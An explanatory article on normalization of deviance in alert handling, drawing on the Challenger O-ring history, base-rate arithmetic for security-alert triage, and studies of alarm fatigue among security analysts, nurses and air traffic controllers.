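# Normalization of deviance in automated monitoring: how alerts come to be silenced or accepted

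## What normalization of deviance means for an alert

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger with a fault its engineers had known about for years. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of thirty-three studies that found the same pattern in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

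Normalization of deviance matters for automated monitoring because a monitoring tool usually only raises an alert, a message that some condition needs attention. People or other software must then decide what the alert means. Over months or years, they may ignore the same alert, filter it out or relabel it as acceptable, until they treat a real warning the same way as the earlier false ones. Vaughan studied engineers reading inspection findings, not software comparing numbers with a limit, but the damage those engineers kept finding worked as an alert. A routine check found a condition that the design ruled out, and somebody had to decide whether the next shuttle could fly.

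### How burnt seals became acceptable

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which workers assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed to seal, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

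Vaughan wanted to know what had happened in between. Drawing on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she put the decisions about the boosters back into the order in which people made them. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes finding a sequence of five steps that recurred launch after launch:

1. An inspection produced a signal of potential danger, such as a burnt ring.
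2. NASA officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

A safe return became part of the evidence at the next review. The first acceptance mattered most, because it replaced the original standard of no damage with a number, and later reviewers compared new damage with that number. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still hold. NASA kept flying on that margin of about five per cent. In January 1985 hot gas got past a primary ring between two booster segments for the first time, and Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the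 calculated maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held, although gas had started to burn it too. NASA flew six more missions between the discovery of this damage and the loss of Challenger.

A moving reference point is dangerous because small increases compound. Suppose a review team accepts any reading up to 10 per cent above the last one it accepted. After ten reviews, the limit can reach about 2.6 times its original value, though the team never raised it by more than 10 per cent at once. A team that allowed the same margin but always measured it from the original limit would have refused the second increase.

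### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, argues that the burnt rings looked like a series of plain warnings only after the accident, and sorts them into three kinds.

A mixed signal is a warning followed by signs that all is well. Engineers would find damage, trace it to a cause as small as a piece of lint on a ring, correct it, and then see several flights return undamaged. A weak signal is hard to interpret, or seems to depend on circumstances too unusual to recur. The damage of January 1985 followed three nights when Florida temperatures fell to about 20°F. Engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, and they did not expect another such cold spell. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who later opposed the Challenger launch, recalled "no scramble to get temperature data".

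A routine signal occurs so often that its repetition becomes reassuring. By mid-1985 nearly every flight came back with some erosion, and the engineers thought they knew why. To make sure that the rings sat properly, NASA had raised the air pressure of a leak test before launch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with problems there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent, by the Presidential Commission's count. The engineers had expected more erosion, so they took it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

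Routine signals are probably the most troublesome kind for anyone who handles alerts. A team can learn exactly when an alert will fire, and even why, without learning how close the system is to failing. Because the team can predict the alert, it can easily think it understands the hazard when it doesn't.

### Why nobody had to break a rule

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. When Vaughan closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations, she found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. She had started from much the same view as the Commission and had chosen the case as an example of organisational misconduct.

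Vaughan concludes that conformity caused the disaster, and the dispute over waivers shows what she means. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, placed a "launch constraint" on the joint problem, a formal flag for a fault serious enough to stop a launch. He then waived it before every later flight. The commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore", but Vaughan found that under NASA's procedures a constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of the result. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman in the booster charts, also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts, because a NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

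Vaughan may overstate this. She holds that the managers followed every launch decision rule, but the Presidential Commission found that Mulloy's part of NASA never reported the launch constraint to higher levels, although the agency's problem-reporting requirements demanded it. Boisjoly raised a different objection when he read her manuscript: "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan reads the word "catastrophe" in his 1985 memo as a bureaucratic category that NASA applied to hundreds of parts. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as a formality. Some people at Thiokol plainly had not come to see the damage as normal. They had failed to change the official decision, though, and Vaughan's definition is about official decisions.

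The point holds despite these objections. In practice, an auditor who looks for people who ignored or hid alerts may find nobody, because each closed alert has a reason and a signature.

### Four conditions that help it along

Vaughan's explanation and later work on organisational accidents point to four conditions, which Barkett and colleagues list together.

Production pressure is the incentive to keep work moving. Under it, safety checks look like delays, and people who urge caution have to prove their case. This can happen without anyone giving an order. A booster manager told Vaughan, "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." He spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints because a booster that sank cost money.

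False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which goes slightly too far, because past success is evidence of safety, though often very weak evidence. Challenger's last launch came after 24 shuttle flights without a loss. If each flight had carried an independent one-in-twenty chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 29 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.95 to the power of 24), so the record could not rule out a risk that high.

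Structural secrecy arises when the division of work and the chain of reporting keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody hides it. Everyone responsible for the shuttle knew about the damaged rings, but the contradictory data dropped out as NASA vetted each launch in a series of reviews. Vaughan describes how thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

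Independent oversight is weakened when the people who are supposed to check a decision lose the means or the standing to dispute it. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests, while an outside safety panel inspected only at long intervals. On the eve of the Challenger launch, NASA and Thiokol argued by telephone about the cold. *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, records that no one thought to invite a safety representative.

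It is uncertain how much these conditions explain. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it leads to failure. Many organisations presumably meet all four conditions and never have an accident. The best evidence that the conditions matter may be that NASA repeated the pattern with a different fault and lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

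### The life of an alert

Normalization can happen at any point between a physical event and someone's response to it. Most monitoring systems can be described in seven stages, and an alert can be lost at any of them because of what people do or how the system is set up.

| Stage | What happens | How the alert can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A sensor, log or inspection records a value | Nobody measures, or the method masks the fault |
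| Threshold | The tool compares the value with a limit | The limit is too loose, or someone loosens it |
| Display | The tool shows the alert to a person or another program | A filter hides it, or it appears without its context |
| Triage | Someone decides whether to investigate, escalate or close it | It waits unread, or a quick look groups it with old false alarms |
| Disposition | Someone records the outcome, such as "benign" or "accepted risk" | The label ends the inquiry while the cause remains |
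| Escalation | Someone passes it to a person with authority | Nobody sends it on, or a summary omits what mattered |
| Action | Someone fixes the cause or stops the operation | The repair waits while the operation continues |

People can build the loss of alerts into a system through suppression or reclassification. Suppression is any setting that stops an alert from being raised or shown, such as a filter, a higher threshold or a disabled sensor. Reclassification moves a known warning into a category that requires less action, without removing its cause. Unlike suppression, which may leave nothing to review, reclassification leaves a record that a later reviewer can question.

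The O-ring warnings failed at every stage, from measurement to display. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, so nobody could inspect their rings. The leak test could miss a fault because, at the lower pressure, putty could hold the air back and a joint could pass even when its primary ring was not sealing. The threshold for acceptable damage rose from none to 0.090 inches. The burnt ring of 1981 never received a tracking number in the problem-reporting system of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, and nobody raised it in the review for the next flight.

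A worse failure of display came on the night before the launch. Managers considered the temperatures only of flights that had returned with damaged rings, which showed no visible pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the flights with undamaged rings, the pattern was clear. Rings between the booster segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

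The February 1984 damage was triaged as "Remedial action-none required", and soon afterwards the problem was recorded as no constraint on future launches. In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the O-ring problem while he was still working on the repair. When the commissioners asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure, but staff marked the problem closed anyway on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, so the final review did not receive the usual reminder of an open problem.

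In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern shrank to a single chart on its way to NASA's top review, and the chart did not mention temperature. That August, however, Thiokol and Marshall managers presented the history of the damage at NASA headquarters. The Presidential Commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. The managers recommended speeding up work on a repair but said it was safe to keep flying. The warning had reached people who could have stopped the launches but who let the flights continue.

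### Fatigue, complacency and legitimate tuning

Alarm fatigue explains only some of this, although people who work with alerts often blame it for all of it. The term means the decline in people's response to alerts after exposure to many false or non-actionable ones. A false alarm is raised when the condition it is meant to detect is absent, while a non-actionable alert may be accurate but calls for no response. The O-ring engineers do not fit this description. They were overworked, but they examined the damage, modelled it and argued about it for years. An organisation can normalize a warning even while studying it carefully. Fewer alerts would help a tired nurse or network analyst, but would have done little for NASA, which needed a different standard of acceptance.

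Complacency means trusting a tool that stays quiet, and so failing to look for problems it has missed. It can set in without any alerts, whereas alarm fatigue requires many. Alarm fatigue can lead to complacency when a team worn down by false alarms silences them, and months later a new colleague assumes the silence means nothing is wrong. Normalization, by contrast, requires at least one warning that people saw and explained away.

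Normalization is hard to distinguish from legitimate tuning because, in both cases, somebody raises a limit and the alerts stop. Every monitoring tool needs adjustment, since its first thresholds are partly guesses, and engineers who learn that a condition is harmless should stop alerting on it. The difference is whether they had new evidence about the hazard or relied only on the fact that no harm had occurred.

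Suppose a tool raises an alert when a server's disk is 80 per cent full, and the team moves the limit to 90. If they have measured that the disk fills by at most one per cent a day and that adding space takes two days, they have evidence that the later alert still leaves ample time. But if their reason is that the disk has passed 80 per cent a dozen times and nothing broke, they have learned very little about the hazard. Someone may have happened to delete files each time. Those occasions may have been near misses, events that could have ended in harm but did not.

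Absence of harm can count as evidence of safety when there have been many exposures under the relevant conditions and any harm would have been noticed. Twenty-four shuttle flights, few of them in cold weather, fell far short of that standard.

The test with 0.095 inches missing was evidence about the hazard, so NASA had some basis for accepting the O-ring damage in 1984. But the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches assumed that the primary ring would seal, and in April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal. Mulloy said this happened because the low-pressure leak test had let a bad nozzle ring through, and that the joints between segments already received the stronger test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had proved wrong, the analysis of the other joints was suspect too.

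New evidence can also justify tightening a limit, and by then NASA's contractor, Thiokol, had such evidence. In a bench test it reported in June 1985, engineers measured how well a compressed ring kept contact as the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The joint temperature for Challenger's last launch was 31°F.

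## Why most alerts are false and when ignoring them is reasonable

A monitoring tool that rarely makes a mistake can still raise alerts that are nearly all false. This happens when the tool checks many events and very few of them are the kind it is meant to detect. Someone who dismisses its alerts unread will be right almost every time, but whether dismissing them is a good decision depends on how much harm missing a real one could do.

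### The base-rate calculation

The positive predictive value of a tool is the share of its alerts that are true. For a tool that looks for attacks on a computer network, it depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all events that are attacks, the detection rate *d* is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless events that raise one. True alerts therefore make up *b × d* of all events, and false alerts make up *(1 − b) × f*. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' rule:

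positive predictive value = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a network produces a million events a day and ten of them are attacks. A detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events.

| | Attacks | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 998,990 |

Only 0.94 per cent of the alerts are true. Catching every attack would raise the figure only to 0.99 per cent, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 8.7 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters so much because there are 99,999 harmless events for every attack.

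People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge probabilities by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

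Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. At one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be true. Axelsson found that a few detectors in published tests came close to the lower rate, but several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He expected a security officer using such an inaccurate detector to learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to check them all. He had no experiments on computer security to support this and relied on studies of industrial plant operators.

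The same arithmetic means that a long quiet spell is almost no evidence that a detector works. In the worked example, the detector's silence is correct more than 99.9999 per cent of the time, but it would still be correct 99.999 per cent of the time if someone unplugged the detector.

### When looking is worth the cost

An alert is worth investigating when the probability that it is true, multiplied by the loss that a prompt investigation would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating. With 0.94 per cent of alerts true, the preventable loss must be more than about 106 times that cost.

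The cost of checking an alert is fairly easy to estimate. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) combine American wage data with their own estimates that a low-severity alert takes ten minutes to handle and a high-severity one takes an hour. This puts the cost at about $10.50 for a low-severity alert and $83 for a high-severity one. In the worked example, checking a low-severity alert would be worth the cost if a real one meant an avoidable loss of more than about $1,100. For a high-severity alert, the threshold is about $8,800. A first check of a low-severity alert takes only two of the ten minutes, which lowers its threshold to about $220.

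The avoided loss is much harder to estimate. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite an IBM figure of $4.88 million for the average data breach. If investigating one true alert in a thousand prevented such a breach, each true alert would be worth $4,880, and even low-severity alerts would justify a full investigation. If the figure were one in ten thousand, they would justify only the two-minute check. Few organisations can know which rate is closer to their own. Casoria and colleagues built their model to test whether language models would save money on this work, and their simulations set the number of undetected errors to zero. They calculate how many missed threats the savings could cover, but do not estimate how many to expect. An organisation that knows what investigations cost but not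 what losses they prevent will probably give more weight to the cost.

Teams can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal costs too much and that ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting can help because each independent alert multiplies the odds of an attack. In the worked example, one alert leaves odds of about 1 to 105 that an attack is under way. If a second detector with the same error rates also raised an alert, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the probability would rise to about 90 per cent. But two rules that react to the same harmless software update provide only one piece of evidence. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

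Ignoring an alert is reasonable when responding would prevent only a small loss, or when a later signal would arrive in time to prevent most of the loss. It is not enough that the alert is probably false.

### How sound dismissals add up

Suppose 1 per cent of a team's alerts are real and the team dismisses 50 a day without investigating. Each dismissal has a 99 per cent chance of being right. Over a week the team dismisses 350 alerts, and the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 97 per cent. On average, three or four of them will be real.

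That alone does not make the policy bad. Checking all 350 alerts would be worthwhile only if each of the 3.5 real ones let someone avoid a loss greater than 100 times the effort of one check, which is also the threshold for checking a single alert.

The policy goes wrong when analysts ask only whether each alert is probably false. The answer is yes all 350 times, whether a real alert would mean a nuisance or the theft of every customer's records. A manager looking at the whole week would have to ask whether the company can tolerate missing three or four real alerts, but that question doesn't come up when an analyst is closing a single one. Averages can also mislead when one loss could ruin the company, because no amount of saved time would make up for it.

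The 97 per cent figure is calculated as if real alerts arrived independently. In fact, one attack often raises many alerts, so a team may go for weeks without a real alert and then receive dozens. These give the team more chances to notice the attack, but only if it examines some of them. If the team dismisses the first because it looks like the earlier false alerts, it will probably dismiss the rest for the same reason.

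Analysts also get much more feedback on needless escalations than on wrong dismissals. Someone who escalates a harmless alert soon hears that it was harmless. But a closed alert may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) points out, so a wrong dismissal can stay hidden until the damage appears.

### What a run of false alarms proves

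Suppose a team investigates 100 alerts from one rule and finds that all of them are false. If *p* is the share of the rule's alerts that are real, the chance of getting 100 false alerts in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 3 per cent of the rule's alerts could still be real. For the detector in the worked example, the chance that 100 alerts are all false is about 39 per cent.

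As a rule of thumb, a run of *n* false alarms with no real alert rules out only the possibility that more than 3/*n* of alerts are real. It takes about 300 false alarms to rule out a real share of 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 per cent. If missing a real alert would be 1,000 times as bad as having to check one, 100 false alarms are far too few to justify ignoring the alerts.

Only properly investigated alerts count as evidence that a type of alert is usually false. If a team closes alerts unread and marks them "benign", those closures add no evidence. Even real investigations leave some doubt. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European company's security centre six cases built from its own alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true in 83 per cent of their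 answers, but only 39 per cent of their explanations gave the actual cause. The study is small, but the gap matters because an analyst who doesn't know why an alert is harmless can't tell when that reason no longer applies.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays the same. Suppose attackers discover a new weakness, and attacks in the worked example rise from 10 to 100 a day. The share of alerts that are real rises from under 1 per cent to 8.7 per cent, and checking an alert is now justified if a missed attack would cost about 12 times as much as the check, down from 106 times. But the total number of alerts grows by only about 8 per cent, which a team could easily put down to a busy day. The old alarms were false, but they came from conditions that no longer exist, so an analyst who keeps averaging them in will underestimate the danger for a long time.

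The consequences of an event can change even when its frequency does not. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a November 2021 attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. The attacker tried to connect to several of the centre's servers and failed. Early the next morning, the attacker reached a misconfigured database server and two minutes later downloaded three files to it, at least one of them malicious. Even many failed attempts on well-configured servers would have shown very little about what would happen on the misconfigured one.

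### How analysts explain false alarms

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' computer systems for attacks. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

The 99 per cent in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a finding, citing the paper for the statement that empirical studies report false-positive rates approaching 99 per cent. In the survey, one participant said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

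The interviewees used "false positive" both for false alarms and for what one of them called a "benign trigger", where the rule correctly detected activity that was legitimate or that the organisation had decided to accept. One manager described rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rules work perfectly, but so many companies run old versions that his team gets a flood of accurate but non-actionable alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alarms behind the 99 per cent were benign triggers.

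Whether an alert is false affects when it is reasonable to ignore it. A better rule could remove a false alarm at no risk. An outdated version of Java, however, is a real weakness, like the burnt O-rings on the space shuttle, and the alert stays accurate however often a team dismisses it. Ignoring it is reasonable only while the reason for accepting the weakness holds, so somebody has to know that reason and check that it still applies. Wei and colleagues sort non-actionable alerts into expected behaviour, flawed rules, faulty data and "undetermined", which is more useful than a single label. But "undetermined" means that there was too little evidence to decide, and classifying such alerts as non-actionable treats a lack of knowledge as a reason to do nothing.

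When alarms really were false, the analysts mostly blamed vendors for writing loose detection rules to catch many variants of an attack. One customer sold furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table. The team could not switch the rule off. Other tools gave a one-sentence description and their logic was secret, so analysts had to work out for themselves why an alarm had gone off.

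Analysts also lacked context about the organisations they watched. One team investigated a surge of strange traffic before discovering that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. In centres that served outside customers, analysts forwarded many doubtful alarms because they feared missing something.

These accounts come from a small group, mostly in Britain, whom the researchers reached through senior managers. Analysts may also be inclined to blame their tools. Still, the accounts fit Axelsson's argument. Loose rules raise the false-alarm rate, and when the base rate is low, even a small increase produces many more false alerts.

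### How many alerts there are

Yang and colleagues measured what the interviewees had estimated. They analysed 115 million network alerts that the supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022, and classified the 14.4 million recorded since December 2020 by cause. Of these, about 49 per cent had benign triggers, 27 per cent came from real attacks that failed, and 24 per cent had no clear explanation. Only 1,114, about 0.01 per cent, came from successful attacks.

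Ndichu and colleagues present the 0.01 per cent as consistent with Axelsson's argument. That is only partly right, because at least three-quarters of the alerts were benign triggers or failed attacks, and a more accurate detector would still have raised them. The figure also depends heavily on the database break-in of November 2021, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts behind it, while two other attacks produced the remaining 13. Without the break-in, the share would have been about one in a million.

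The centre averaged 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. From December 2020, after it had begun blocking suspicious addresses automatically, it averaged about 24,000, of which nearly 13,800 still needed handling. At two minutes each, a first check of those 13,800 alerts would have taken about 460 hours of work a day, far more than its nine-member security team could do. A team in that position has to choose which alerts to ignore.

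More recent figures vary widely. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts in under six days from 44 of a company's servers, with one tool and only six detection rules. An attack they had staged caused 1,866 of the alerts, and ordinary activity caused the rest, about 2,300 a day. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a working security operations centre received thousands of raw alerts a day, and that hundreds of high-priority ones still needed manual investigation after filtering. Casoria and colleagues cite a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and nearly 1,000 in the largest environments, but also cite other reports of well over 10,000.

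Much of this variation probably depends on the stage at which people count alerts. Raw detections can outnumber the alerts that reach an analyst many times over, so 100 alerts a day may mean a quiet network or a strict filter. The counts also leave out attacks that raise no alert. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, even if the team had read every alert.

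## How false alarms and near misses change people's responses

People who work with unreliable alarms answer fewer of them and take longer to answer the rest. This is not necessarily dangerous, because the alarms they skip may all be false. It is harder to establish whether they also start to neglect real alarms, and studies in laboratories, hospitals and air traffic control have had different results.

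### Answering alarms in proportion

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students during a demanding hand-and-eye task with alarms like those in an airliner's cockpit. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they could expect them to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10 per cent answered either all of the alarms or none.

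Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true usually produces more errors than a simpler rule would. Suppose 75 per cent of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and misses a quarter of the true alarms. When 25 per cent are true, matching misses three-quarters of the true ones. If alarms look alike, weighing the burden of a check against the loss it would prevent leads to the same decision for each, which supports answering all of them or none. One advantage of matching is that people still answer some alarms and so can find out if they become more reliable, whereas people who never answer won't.

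Bliss and colleagues counted how often people responded. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded and found that they took longer when fewer of the warnings were true. How much a delay matters depends on the hazard. An hour makes little difference when a disk is filling by one per cent a day, but it is too long to help a patient whose heart has stopped.

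Ignoring an alarm can also help people immediately with their other work, while the penalty for ignoring it may never come. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the tracking task.

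These experiments used students, who had no lives at stake. The least reliable alarms that Bliss and colleagues tested were true 25 per cent of the time, far more often than many real alarms. If people responded to only 1 per cent of alarms because only 1 per cent were true, they would miss 99 of every 100 real events, but the experiment can't show whether people would do this.

### Alarms in hospitals

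Some hospital alarms have much lower predictive values. In March 2013, bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues had nurse scientists review 12,671 alarms that had signalled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, and the reviewers judged 88.8 per cent of them false.

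One patient produced 45 per cent of the alarms checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the rest were false too.

About one heart alarm in nine was true overall, but the share varied widely by type. About 3 per cent of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, were true, compared with two-thirds of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A nurse who knew only the average would badly underestimate how often alarms for ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous kind, are true.

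Even true alarms often required no treatment. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do describe a widely reported death in 2010 in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. The case shows that staff can miss a real alarm, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

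Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital to measure how they responded to alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent were non-actionable in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward. For potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

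| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as the number of alarms increased. After 80 alarms on the ward, the median response was no slower than after a handful, but a quarter of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. Nurses there seem to have kept answering some alarms promptly while taking much longer to answer others.

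This is probably the best-known field evidence for alarm fatigue, but it is weaker than it looks. The busiest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms, and the sample was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. Slow responses could also cause more alarms, because a loose sensor keeps setting them off until a nurse who is busy with another patient can fix it. "Potentially critical" described the type of alarm, not the patient's condition, so most of the slow responses probably did no harm.

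The same hospital later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the average response to actionable alarms took less than a minute. The hospital infers that its nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. They may have been, but the average is based on at most 50 alarms, so the fast responses could also be partly due to chance.

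Similarly, frequent alarms in Swedish emergency departments delayed responses to milder alarms much more than to severe ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a milder one. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add about one second to the median for severe alarms, but fewer than five to add a second for milder ones. By these estimates, an increase from 100 to 350 alarms an hour would delay responses to severe alarms by two seconds and to milder ones by about 52.

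Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that staff stop listening to all alarms. But Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false, and staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient properly. Some of the 20 staff they interviewed thought that frequent alarms delayed responses, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to severe ones, and both views may be correct.

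Waiting to respond often looks like the right decision, too. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who finished another job first would usually find that the alarm had stopped.

### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts to see whether false ones caused a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers ignore true alerts or respond late. Overall, 45 per cent of the alerts were false, and the rate varied from 28 to 58 per cent.

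Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, compared five facilities and found that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

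The comparison by Wickens and colleagues is good evidence about controllers who see roughly one false alert for every true one. It is much weaker evidence about people whose alarms are nearly all false, as some controllers' are. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false. The comparison also could not show how controllers would behave with an almost perfect system, because every false-alert rate in it was at least 28 per cent.

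Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often and when air traffic controllers responded. That is reasonable if controllers judge alerts well, but the estimate can't show whether they do, because a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance.

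### Telling real alarms from false ones

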